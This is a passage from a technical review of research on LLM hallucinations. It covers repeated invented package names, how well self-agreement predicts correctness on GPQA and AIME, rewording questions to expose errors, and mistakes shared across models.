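In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) checked 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models for software packages that don't exist. Of the 2.23 million package names the models produced, 19.7 percent were invented. The average was 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones.

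To see whether the invented names were random, they took 500 prompts that had each produced one and reran each prompt ten times. The same name came back every time for 43 percent of the prompts, never for 39 percent, and some of the time for the other 18 percent. Most of these errors were therefore either consistent or close to random, much like the two kinds Tan and colleagues describe.

Repetition is weak evidence that a name is real, because 43 percent of invented names also come back in all ten reruns. The likelihood ratio in favour of a name that does so being real is at most 1/0.43, or about 2.3, and reaches that only if real names always come back. If the model invents one name in twenty, ten repeats raise the odds that a name is real from 19 to 1 to at most 44 to 1. Looking the name up in the registry gives much stronger evidence, unless an attacker has already registered the invented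 name.

Models still invent package names when random sampling is turned off. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7 percent of their Python package names under ordinary sampling and 19.3 percent under greedy decoding, so most of the inventions don't depend on chance.

Asking the model a different question sometimes exposes the error. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mix of real and invented names and asked whether each one named a valid Python package. Three models were right more than 75 percent of the time about names from their own code, while CodeLlama called most names valid. The test didn't separate invented names that recur across samples from those that don't, and Tan and colleagues' results for self-evaluation suggest the recurring ones would be harder to catch.

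### Newer models and the same invented names

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. The models invented 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages they mentioned, about the same as the best commercial models of 2024. Churilov drew only one sample per prompt, so the 43 percent figure for repetition still comes only from the older models.

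In the new data, all five models produced the same 104 of the 2,282 distinct invented names, or just under 5 percent. On average, any two models shared 22 percent of the names that either had invented. These figures probably understate the overlap, because one sample per prompt can miss a name that a model would often give. In the 2024 study, 81 percent of the distinct names each came from a single model, even though several of the 16 models belonged to the same family.

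Some names that looked like shared errors were correct. Of the 139 names in an earlier version of Churilov's list, 26 came only from correct import statements, which call a package by a different name from the one in the registry, and another five belonged to packages that already existed. More than a fifth of the supposedly unanimous errors were therefore faults in the checking. SciQ or TriviaQA may have a similar problem, though these figures don't show how large it would be.

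*When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (Zheng, Guan and Liu, 2026) found that about 22 percent of the names that models' code gave for crates, the packages of the Rust programming language, were invalid. Many of the invalid names belonged to modules, which are parts of a crate, that the models had treated as separate crates. Of these module errors, 55 percent appeared in more than one model's code, compared with 25 percent of the other errors. The rate of invalid names hardly changed with temperature, or with size across six Qwen2.5-Coder models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

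The Rust figures need some caution because the software that extracted the names may have introduced some of the errors. The ten most common invalid names include "tu32" and "thashset", which look like the real type names u32 and HashSet with a stray "t" from a tab character. Extraction errors like these would be the same at any model size or temperature.

### Possible causes

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases that later training introduces, but they did not test either explanation.

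If popular misconceptions were the main cause, models trained on much the same web pages should often make the same errors. The low overlap between Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-70B is evidence against this as a general explanation, though it would be stronger evidence if the two models were the same size. Misconceptions could still explain the errors that many models share. Churilov suggests that every company's models learn informal package names from tutorials that use them, but didn't trace any of the 104 names to such a source.

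Spracklen and colleagues tested two simpler explanations for invented packages. Models might be repeating the names of packages that once existed, but only 0.17 percent of the invented Python names belonged to packages that their owners or the registry had deleted. Models might also be using names from other programming languages, and 8.7 percent of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages. Together, these explanations cover less than a tenth of the names. Spracklen and colleagues didn't test the recurring names separately, and they regard the underlying cause as an open question.

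Training text can also mislead a model without containing a false statement. If most people with a certain surname in the text are Italian, a model might call a Brazilian with that surname Italian every time. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested such spurious correlations in controlled experiments with synthetic data and found that they led to confident errors that detectors missed. Similar errors appeared in leading open and commercial models. The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, a model that generalizes well must rely on these correlations. A model that only memorized its training data would make errors that are easy to detect, but it would generalize badly. This is the most direct test of any of these causes, although it concerns confident errors and not specifically those that return in every sample.

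Later training could make a model repeat an error more consistently. Suppose a model trained only to predict text wrongly gives G12D as sotorasib's target with probability 0.7. Ten samples would all contain the mistake about 3 percent of the time. If further training raised the probability to 0.99, all ten would contain it about 90 percent of the time, even though the model had learned nothing new about the drug.

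Several comparisons fit this account, including Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that assistants were overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Formatting the prompt as a chat added another 2.7 points of calibration error. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the question's wording accounted for more of the variation in the chat version's answers, as one would expect if the answers to any single wording had narrowed.

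None of these comparisons measures how many errors were self-consistent before and after the later training. Tan and colleagues' scaling results can't show the change either, because all nine of their models were chat versions. A direct test would put the same questions to a base model and its chat version at the same temperature, and count the questions where the base model's wrong answers varied but the chat version gave the same wrong answer every time.

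## An audit of agreement and accuracy on graduate-level science questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often language models' wrong answers came with high self-agreement. The audit covered three OpenAI models from April 2025: gpt-4.1 and two smaller versions, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-4.1-nano. It used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. The models got about half of these questions wrong, which left many wrong answers to examine. The audit also used 196 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

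The samples came from 53 students in a graduate computer science course. Each student compared two setups on the same questions: nano against mini, mini against gpt-4.1, or mini with and without a chain of thought. Each entry holds the 50 samples a student drew for one question in one setup, at a temperature of 1. The 5,300 entries contain 265,000 samples. The students' questions overlapped, so an average of 2.5 students ran each question in a given setup. Ding counted an entry as right when its most common answer matched the reference answer.

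### How well agreement separated right from wrong

Ding ranked the entries by self-agreement and computed the rank correlation with correctness, which is 0 when the two are unrelated. All twelve correlations, one for each of the six setups on each of the two benchmarks, were reliably above zero. They were lower on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38) than on AIME (0.31 to 0.59), and gpt-4.1 had the lowest on both.

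These correlations slightly understate the relationship because correctness has only two values. When half the entries are right, even a perfect ranking can't give a correlation above about 0.87. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed the released data and reported AUROC scores, where chance is 0.5. On GPQA, gpt-4.1 scored 0.61 and mini 0.68, and on AIME they scored 0.74 and 0.85.

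Guessing explains part of the difference between the benchmarks. Suppose a model knows the answers to 31 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 69, getting 17 of them right. Its total is 48 right answers, about the same as gpt-4.1's. Nothing in the samples can distinguish the 17 lucky guesses from the 52 unlucky ones. Althoubi derives a formula for this case, which shows that no signal taken from the model's own output could score above 0.82. But gpt-4.1's score of 0.61 is far below that, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

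### What high agreement is worth

In 77 percent of gpt-4.1's GPQA entries, at least 80 percent of the samples gave the same answer. That answer was wrong in 48 percent of those entries.

By these figures, 48 out of 100 entries are right and 52 are wrong. Of the 77 with high agreement, about 40 are right and 37 wrong. High agreement therefore occurs in 83 percent of the right entries and 71 percent of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. The last column below, which isn't in Ding's paper, gives this ratio for every setup on GPQA.

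| Setup | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Right, all entries | Right, high-agreement entries | Likelihood ratio (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano | 50% | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| mini, compared with nano | 67% | 51% | 57% | 1.3 |
| mini, compared with chain of thought | 59% | 52% | 61% | 1.4 |
| mini, compared with gpt-4.1 | 62% | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| mini with chain of thought | 59% | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
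| gpt-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

The ratio ranged from 1.3 to 1.6 across the three groups of students that ran mini without a chain of thought, so small differences in the last column mean little. The 48 percent error rate is also uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 40 to 56 percent.

The 80 percent threshold groups unanimous entries with less decisive ones, but the same calculation can be done from Zhang and colleagues' figures for entries in which all 50 samples matched. Half of gpt-4.1's GPQA entries were unanimous, and 59 percent of those were right, which gives a ratio of 1.6. The ratio is 2.7 for mini and 3.5 for mini with a chain of thought. By subtraction, when between 40 and 49 of gpt-4.1's samples matched, the shared answer was right only about 39 percent of the time, which is below the model's average. So a developer who uses agreement on such questions should treat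 even a few samples that differ as a warning.

Even when the ratio is high, an answer can be more likely wrong than right. In the fifth of gpt-4.1's AIME entries with the most agreement, 42 percent were right, compared with 17 percent of all its AIME entries. That is a ratio of 3.6, higher than any of the GPQA ratios.

### When a user objects

Suppose a user objects to gpt-4.1's answer to a GPQA question, and the developer's software finds that at least 80 percent of 50 samples support the answer. That agreement raises the chance that the answer is right from 48 percent to 52 percent. If the user is twice as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, the objection halves the odds and the chance falls to 35 percent, so even this modest objection outweighs the agreement.

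For mini with a chain of thought, the same objection lowers the chance that the answer is right from 72 to 56 percent, so the answer is still probably right. If all 50 samples match, the chance after the objection is 42 percent for gpt-4.1 and 71 percent for mini. Under the same rule for holding firm, mini would therefore defend mostly right answers and gpt-4.1 mostly wrong ones, although both models come from the same company and family.

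On the questions that the same students gave to both models, the larger one, gpt-4.1, had an average self-agreement of 89 percent, compared with 82 percent for mini without a chain of thought, but it was right slightly less often. Ding mentions training on human preferences as a possible cause, which would fit Nakkiran and colleagues' results, but the audit doesn't test it.

### The same errors from different students

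Some errors recurred across students. Ding called an entry confidently wrong if at least 80 percent of its samples agreed and no more than 30 percent were right. On 28 percent of the GPQA questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran it, and on 50 percent it was confidently wrong for at least one. The 28 percent figure is less striking because only one or two students ran some of the questions. On two questions whose right answer was B, every student's samples settled on C in several setups.

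Other near-unanimous answers changed when a different student asked the same question. Zhang and colleagues paired entries in which two students had put the same GPQA question to mini. The most common answer differed in 40 percent of the pairs, and in 17 percent of those where one chosen entry had at least 98 percent agreement. The students wrote their own prompts, so some of this variation probably comes from the wording.

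A model's answers to a multiple-choice question can also agree because it favors a letter, whatever the option says. To test for this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, with the right answer under each letter 12 times, and drew 50 samples per question with the options in their original order and in two random orders. A model that knows the answer should choose the same option wherever it appears. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35 percent of the questions for mini and 56 percent for gpt-4.1. Both models also chose D only about 15 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from an even spread.

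Ding concludes that a meaningful share of the agreement on GPQA comes from answer position. The instability of the answers supports this. Shuffling also lowered mini's accuracy from 50 to 29 percent and gpt-4.1's from 46 to 39, which is harder to explain. A simple preference for certain letters shouldn't cause this drop, since the right answers were spread evenly over the letters and a random shuffle keeps them roughly even. The drop could be chance, as there were only 48 questions and the intervals overlap. It could also come from a mistake in relabelling the shuffled answers, or from the models having seen the questions in their original order.

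### A small check on Claude

Ding also ran 48 GPQA questions on three of Anthropic's models, with ten samples per question from each model. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, had at least 80 percent agreement on 88 percent of the questions, and 36 percent of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the error rate at high agreement was 20 percent. These figures give high agreement a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for Opus and 2.3 for Sonnet.

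This resembles the pattern in the GPT-4.1 family, but the evidence is weak. Sonnet's overall accuracy was 63 percent and Opus's was 58, a difference of about two questions. Ding couldn't control the temperature, and the models reasoned internally even when prompted for a direct answer.

The Claude models also shared some errors with gpt-4.1. When gpt-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10 of 14 for Sonnet and 6 of 12 for Opus. Given how often each model picked each letter, chance alone would produce a match in 27 to 38 percent of cases. Opus's excess over chance could be luck. All four models missed six of the 46 questions they had in common. On one of these six, all four answered D and the reference answer was B, so either they share a mistake or the reference is wrong.

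### Deciding when to stop sampling

Agreement was much more useful for reducing the number of samples. Ding simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. It needed 19.8 samples on average instead of 50, with the same error rate, and 82 percent fewer for mini with a chain of thought. The rule only has to predict which answer would win a longer vote, and it can do that just as well when that answer is wrong.

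*When Self-Consistency Backfires* also found that agreement was more useful for saving samples than for catching errors, in two small models that don't reason at length. It tested a rule that draws eight samples per GPQA question, accepts the most common answer if at least 75 percent agree, and otherwise takes a vote among 64 samples. The rule's accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of that from always using 64 samples, and it used 63 percent as many samples for Qwen2.5-7B and 71 percent as many for Llama-3-8B. But the answers with the highest agreement were right only 52.5 percent of the time for Qwen and 28.6 percent for Llama. Llama's answers were less accurate at the highest agreement than at the lowest.

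Ding also tried sending questions to a more expensive model when a cheaper model's answers showed low agreement. The best version got 36 percent right, compared with 40 percent for using mini on every question, because the low-agreement questions went to gpt-4.1, which was no better at them.

### Weaknesses of the audit

The students didn't record which dated version of each model they used, so some differences could reflect an update by OpenAI. Ding therefore reran 48 GPQA questions on versions from April 2025, with a fixed prompt and 20 samples each. gpt-4.1 again agreed with itself more than mini did (89 against 82 percent on average), and both were right 48 percent of the time. The gap in rank correlation shrank (0.35 against 0.41) and is within noise. The rerun confirms that gpt-4.1's extra agreement brought no extra accuracy, but it provides little evidence on whether agreement is a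 worse guide for gpt-4.1 than for mini. Ding also chose to compare these two models after seeing earlier analyses.

Zhang and colleagues' main analysis gives some idea of how much the students' prompts mattered. For each question, they used the other students' samples to estimate which wrong answers the model preferred, simulated independent draws from those preferences, and compared the simulated agreement on wrong answers with the actual agreement. The simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement on GPQA and 59 to 78 percent on AIME. When they ran five open models themselves with a single fixed protocol, the simulation reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both benchmarks. They can't separate the effect of the models from that of the protocol, but the shortfall in the students' data is what one would expect if each student's prompt pulled the samples towards a slightly different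 answer.

Ding acknowledges that some GPQA questions may have ambiguous or wrong reference answers. These would inflate the 48 percent error rate at high agreement but hardly change the likelihood ratio. If 5 of the 37 confident errors per 100 entries were actually correct, the error rate would fall to 42 percent, while the ratio would rise only from 1.17 to 1.25.

Many of the confident errors on AIME had no answer that the software could read, so they are weaker evidence about firmly held mistakes. Two benchmarks of hard questions with short answers are also a narrow basis for conclusions about users' questions, most of which are easier for a model and many of which are not multiple choice.

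### Models trained to reason

The main audit includes no reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Several studies from 2026 tested such models, and their results are more favourable to self-agreement.

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested nine open reasoning models with up to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and trivia questions. They measured self-agreement by drawing 100 samples per question, and found that it tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset. They then trained a predictor to estimate, from a single answer, how likely a second sample was to match it. They trained it only on whether pairs of samples matched, without reference answers, yet its confidence was much better calibrated to correctness than the models'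 token probabilities. This could happen only if agreement and correctness usually occurred together.

Zollo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the predictor's confidence can differ from self-agreement. The proof doesn't cover the gap between self-agreement and correctness, so even a perfect predictor of agreement would assign full confidence to a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

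Self-agreement was also a better guide to correctness for reasoning models on Ding's two benchmarks. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three of these models, with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With eight samples per question, self-agreement had an average AUROC of 0.75 on GPQA Diamond and 0.90 on AIME, compared with 0.61 and 0.74 for gpt-4.1. The models' stated confidence, averaged over the samples that gave the winning answer, did better on GPQA, at 0.81. Combining the two signals reached 0.80 with only two samples, so a developer with a small budget would gain more by asking for confidence than by drawing six more samples.

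It isn't clear that reasoning itself explains the high scores. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), which tested models that answer questions about images, reasoning improved the calibration of self-agreement in all 16 comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. The average gap between agreement and accuracy fell from 0.450 to 0.352 for one small model and from 0.310 to 0.304 for a larger one. But when Althoubi compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, self-agreement had a slightly lower AUROC with reasoning on. On competition mathematics, the AUROC for the two model sizes was 0.92 and 0.94 with reasoning on, and 0.95 and 0.96 with it off. It was also slightly lower with reasoning on for the other four benchmarks combined. Since the weights were the same in both modes, the high scores must be due in large part to the models and the questions.

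A model can also be well calibrated on easier questions even if unanimity has a weak likelihood ratio. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of grade-school problems, and on 97 percent of those where its samples are unanimous. Unanimity then has a ratio of only 1.7, about the same as for gpt-4.1 on GPQA. But if an objection halved the odds, a unanimous answer would still have a 94 percent chance of being right, because the model rarely gets these problems wrong.

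## Asking the same model in different words

A mistake that appears in every sample may still depend on how the user worded the question. A developer can test for this by rewording the question and sampling again, which requires no second model or outside documents. This check can also pass Schupbach's test, because a mistake tied to one wording should disappear under another.

### Spread within and between wordings

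The full check has four steps, though some of the methods below simplify it, for instance by taking only one answer per wording.

1. Write m rewordings that keep the meaning, and discard any that don't.
2. Sample several answers to each wording, every one in a fresh conversation.
3. Group all the answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does.
4. Compare how much the answers vary within each wording with how much they vary from one wording to another.

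The fourth step has an exact form. Let pᵢ be the distribution of answers under wording i, and let p̄ be the average of these distributions over all m wordings. Then

H(p̄) = (1/m) Σ H(pᵢ) + (1/m) Σ D(pᵢ ‖ p̄).

The left side is the entropy of the pooled answers. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the answers to a single wording. In the second term, D(pᵢ ‖ p̄) is the sum over answers a of pᵢ(a) log[pᵢ(a)/p̄(a)], which measures how much the distribution of answers to wording i differs from the pooled distribution. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise.

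Suppose a developer asks a model the same question in five wordings and samples ten answers to each. Three wordings always give answer A and two always give B. The entropy within each wording is zero, but the pooled answers are 60 percent A and 40 percent B, so their entropy is 0.97 bits, all of it due to differences between wordings. Someone who sampled only one wording, whichever it was, would have seen ten matching answers and an entropy of zero.

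| Answers under five wordings | Pooled entropy (bits) | Within wordings | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five always give A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three always give A, two always give B | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Each gives A 60% of the time and B 40% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |

Researchers interpret the last column in different ways. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) compares clarified versions of an ambiguous question and attributes the disagreement between them to the question. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) describes changing the prompt as a way to learn about the model's limits. Both interpretations can be right. If a question has two readings, A and B may each be correct under one of them. Disagreement proves that at least one answer is wrong only when every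 wording asks the same thing.

Separating the two terms takes several samples per wording. With one random sample from each of five wordings, the second and third rows of the table could both produce three As and two Bs. *Mapping from Meaning* measures the share of variation that lies between wordings and compares it with the share expected by chance. With six samples from each of two wordings, the share expected by chance is 17 percent, and Llama 2's chat version showed 38 percent on TriviaQA. With two samples from each of six wordings, the share expected by chance is 50 percent, and the same model showed 53.5 percent, which is too close to chance to reveal much.

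### The first methods

In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 "Is 3691 a prime number?" It kept answering no, usually with the false explanation that 3691 is divisible by 7 and 13. When they asked "Is the number 3691 prime?", it correctly answered yes.

SAC3 has the model reword the question ten times, checks that each rewording means the same as the original, and takes one answer to each. Its score is the share of these answers that disagree with the original answer. It compares each question and answer together, because "no" to one wording can mean the same as "yes" to another. The baseline was ten answers to the original question, sampled at a temperature of 1.

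On 500 questions about prime numbers, the AUROC was 0.66 for resampling and 0.99 for rewording. On 500 questions about whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, it was 0.56 for resampling and nearly 1 for rewording. Zhang and colleagues also tested sets of only wrong answers, flagging an answer when its score passed one half. Resampling caught 30 percent of the wrong senator answers and rewording caught 97 percent, so rewording must have caught at least 95 percent of the errors that resampling missed. The same calculation gives at least 86 percent for the prime numbers.

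These are the most direct figures on errors that resampling misses, but the test made it unusually easy for rewording to do well. Every number in the set was prime, and the right answer to every senator question was no. A model that switched to "yes" for any reworded question about primes would have scored perfectly without checking any numbers. Zhang and colleagues also used a template to write the wrong answers instead of collecting the model's own. On two sets of open questions, where they labeled GPT-3.5's own answers by hand, rewording raised the AUROC only from 0.74 to 0.81 on one set and from 0.71 to 0.77 on the other.

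*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. When asked whether Jay-Z would reach 60 before Kendrick Lamar, who is much younger, GPT-3 put 92 percent probability on the wrong answer. Four rewordings of the question produced two "yes" answers and two "no" answers. The method measures confidence in each answer by its average similarity to the answers from the altered prompts, with less weight on prompts that differ more from the original.

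SPUQ cut calibration error by about half on average compared with earlier methods, across five models and four question sets. It isn't clear how much of this came from rewording, because the method can also change the temperature. When Gao and colleagues tuned it for GPT-4 on one benchmark, all five tuning runs ended with a higher temperature, which makes an overconfident model's answers more varied even without rewording. In more than half the cases, paraphrasing worked better than both of their other ways of altering a prompt, adding meaningless characters and changing the system message.

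Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, tested four kinds of rewording on multiple-choice science questions, from swapping in synonyms to adding context. They reported AUROC gains of 0.1 to 0.4 over a baseline that trusted every answer completely and therefore scored 0.5 by definition. Their comparison with sampling answers to a single wording is more useful. For Mistral-7B on the harder of two ARC benchmarks, single-wording sampling scored 0.60, while sampling across rewordings scored 0.82 to 0.86. For Llama-2-13B, single-wording sampling beat sampling across any kind of rewording on all three benchmarks, though the best rewordings did about as well as single-wording sampling, or slightly better, when the model answered greedily.

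### The same number of samples, spread over more wordings

*Mapping from Meaning* offers the fairest comparison, because it held the temperature and the number of samples fixed. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, these were the AUROC scores for semantic entropy:

| Samples | Wordings × samples each | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 × 6 | 0.756 |
| 6 | 6 × 1 | 0.803 |
| 12 | 1 × 12 | 0.801 |
| 12 | 4 × 3 | 0.831 |
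| 12 | 6 × 2 | 0.820 |

Six samples from six wordings did as well as twelve from one wording. On the harder Natural Questions set, spreading twelve samples over six wordings raised the score only from 0.611 to 0.633. For a developer already paying for a fixed number of samples, rewording adds almost no cost and helps a little. SAC3's and SPUQ's results both level off at about five rewordings.

The gain depended on the model's training. With twelve samples and a different measure of spread, using six wordings instead of one raised the score of Llama 2's chat version on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836, but that of the base version only from 0.875 to 0.881. This fits the account that later training narrows the range of answers a model gives to any single wording. Rewording recovers some of that range, but the chat model still scored below the base model in this test.

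All these models are old, and an AUROC over all errors mixes those that resampling already catches with those it misses. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) shows that resampling is barely better than chance at detecting the second kind. Among answers to which the model gave at least 95 percent probability, resampling had an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance. Rewording the question would improve on resampling if it exposed even some of these errors.

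### How often newer models change their answers

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded questions from four benchmarks and put them to 13 models. SimpleQA covers obscure facts, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling couldn't cause any differences. Faghih and colleagues graded each answer to a factual question as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and counted the questions on which the grade changed with the wording.

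| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 21% | 15% | 8% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 35% | 26% | 16% | 12% |
| Llama-3 8B | 33% | 36% | 34% | 24% |

Average accuracy reflected little of this variation, because answers that became wrong under a new wording largely offset those that became right. *The Wording Effect* (2026) measures these two changes separately, as negative and positive drift. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, larger models and models that reasoned at length were more consistent, but a good deal of variation remained.

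These percentages overstate what rewording adds to ordinary sampling. Suppose a model gives A with probability 0.51 under one wording and 0.49 under another. Its greedy answer changes, but ten samples of either wording would already have shown that its answers were split. Faghih and colleagues didn't sample each wording repeatedly, so their results don't show how many of the changed answers would have been unanimous under repeated sampling. Unanimous answers probably change less often, since in the GPQA audit gpt-4.1-mini's near-unanimous answers changed less than half as often as its answers in general when a second student asked the same question.

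### Mistakes that rewording can expose

Rewording works best when the model can produce the right answer but something in the prompt leads it elsewhere. *HACK* (2025) found that when models gave wrong answers to questions they were able to answer correctly, they did so with high certainty in 9 to 43 percent of cases. Some examples in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) have both high probability and low semantic entropy, so resampling would not flag them. Rewording is promising for these errors because the model has the knowledge and a different prompt might bring it out. But rewording can also lead a model from a right answer to a wrong one. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies questions that a model answers correctly as first worded but gets wrong in an equivalent form.

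The order of the options in a multiple-choice question can have the same effect, as Ding's shuffling test suggested, and rewording only the question doesn't change that order.

A false premise is harder to deal with because every faithful rewording of the question contains it too. For example, a user who asks why sotorasib binds to KRAS G12D wrongly assumes that it does. "What does sotorasib bind to?" removes the premise, but a filter for equivalent meaning would reject it because it asks something else. To catch a planted premise, a developer has to write a neutral question deliberately.

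### Mistakes that survive

If a model has wrongly learned that sotorasib targets G12D, it will probably give that answer however the user words the question. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) uses rewordings to measure a model's sensitivity to phrasing and, separately, several adapted versions of the model to estimate gaps in its knowledge.

In a medical example from Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, a model must choose a drug for a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and has symptoms that suggest Lyme disease. Llama-3-8B changed its wrong answer when the order of the options changed. The instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, which carries known risks in pregnancy. Across 16 older models, most errors on TruthfulQA persisted when the prompt changed, while a much larger share of errors on the medical benchmark varied. One test reordered worked examples and the other reordered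 answer options, so the questions may not explain all of the difference. But the difference is what one would expect if models learn popular misconceptions as facts and guess at difficult medical questions.

Faghih and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for a newer model. GPT-4.1's grade stayed the same under every wording for 70 percent of the SimpleQA questions. In the original wording, it answered 38 percent of the questions correctly and declined to answer about 11 percent. Even if its grade never changed on any of those questions, it must have been wrong under every wording on at least 21 percent of all the questions, or about two-fifths of those it first got wrong. Its wrong answers to a question may have differed between wordings, because the grading doesn't distinguish one wrong answer from another. Comparing the answers themselves would have exposed some of these errors.

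### Rewordings that change the question

A bad rewording can make a correct answer look unstable. When Yang and colleagues had Mistral-7B answer rewordings of each question and took the most common answer, its accuracy on the harder ARC benchmark fell from 74 percent to between 53 and 62 percent. They suspect that some rewordings destroyed the question's meaning. This also makes their AUROC scores harder to interpret, because the method may have caused some of the errors it detected.

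Even the sample paraphrase in their instructions changes the question's meaning. The original asks which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands together. The paraphrase asks two slightly different questions: how George can produce the most heat, and which part of the skin would be most effective.

Faghih and colleagues checked their rewordings more carefully. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original. The same model then checked that each rewording asked for the same information as the original, and a separate model checked that the two entailed each other. Human reviewers agreed with the result for 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 pairs, depending on the dataset.

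That still leaves room for a few bad rewordings, which may matter on GSM8K. All 13 models had an average accuracy across wordings 3 to 6 points lower than on the original problems, whether they scored 63 percent or 95 on the originals. If about one rewording in twenty had broken the problem, weak and strong models would show a similar loss, as they did here. The loss could also mean that the models had seen the original problems in training. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks with several judges left their conclusions unchanged, which counts against the explanation that rewordings broke the problems.

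A rewording can also make a question easier. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) checked 400 rewordings written by a model and found that changes of meaning were rare. But one rewording mentioned "the remaining 3" pen pals where the original said that someone had five and stopped writing to two, so the subtraction was already done. "Which KRAS mutation does sotorasib target?" also gives away half the answer.

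When the model that answers the question also writes the rewordings, it may build its own misreading into them. If it takes "first" to mean "most important", its rewordings may say "most important". It may then approve them if it also judges whether they are equivalent to the original. The answers will agree because they all respond to the same misread question. A different model or a person can write the rewordings to avoid this, though the answers still come from the model under test.

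The model should also answer without seeing the other rewordings. Faghih and colleagues had models write several paraphrases of a question and then answer while seeing them. On SimpleQA, this raised Qwen3 8B's correct answers from 2.7 to 4.0 percent, but its wrong answers rose from 48 to 76 percent because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-4.1's results hardly changed.

### How much the extra agreement is worth

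None of these studies reworded the questions that a model had unanimously answered wrong, so the likelihood ratio for agreement across wordings has to come from assumptions. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model gave unanimous answers to 740, of which 680 were right and 60 wrong. Suppose 90 percent of the right answers stay the same across five rewordings. The last two columns show the odds that an answer is right after this check, compared with 11 to 1 before it.

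| Unanimous wrong answers that survive | Likelihood ratio for surviving | Odds if the answer survives | Odds if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 | 51 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 20 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 11 to 1 | 11 to 1 |

The first row might describe yes-or-no questions like those about prime numbers, where a small change in phrasing can reverse the answer. The last row describes questions about a popular misconception or a fact the model has learned wrongly. The modest gains on open questions suggest that most factual questions fall between these rows but don't show where.

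A changed answer is often more useful than an unchanged one. In the middle row, the odds that the original answer is right rise by a factor of 1.8 if it stays the same across the rewordings and fall by a factor of five if it changes. When it changes, the developer should check whether the rewordings ask the same question, because even in that row the original answer is right about 70 percent of the time.

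## How often different models make the same mistake

Rewording a question can't expose a mistake that a model makes under every wording, but another company's model might not make the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong.

Kim and colleagues used answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models on a shared set of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and computed the share on which both chose the same option. Including the other questions would have hidden how often models make the same mistake, because accurate models agree on most questions by being right.

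HELM's questions have four options, so two models that both answer wrong would choose the same wrong option a third of the time if they picked at random. The average pair did so 60 percent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average pair matched 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent for random picking. Nearly every pair on both leaderboards matched more often than they would have by picking at random.

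Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would tend to choose the same wrong answers more often than random picking predicts. The excess therefore doesn't show that the models learned their mistakes from the same source. Whatever its cause, it makes their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right.

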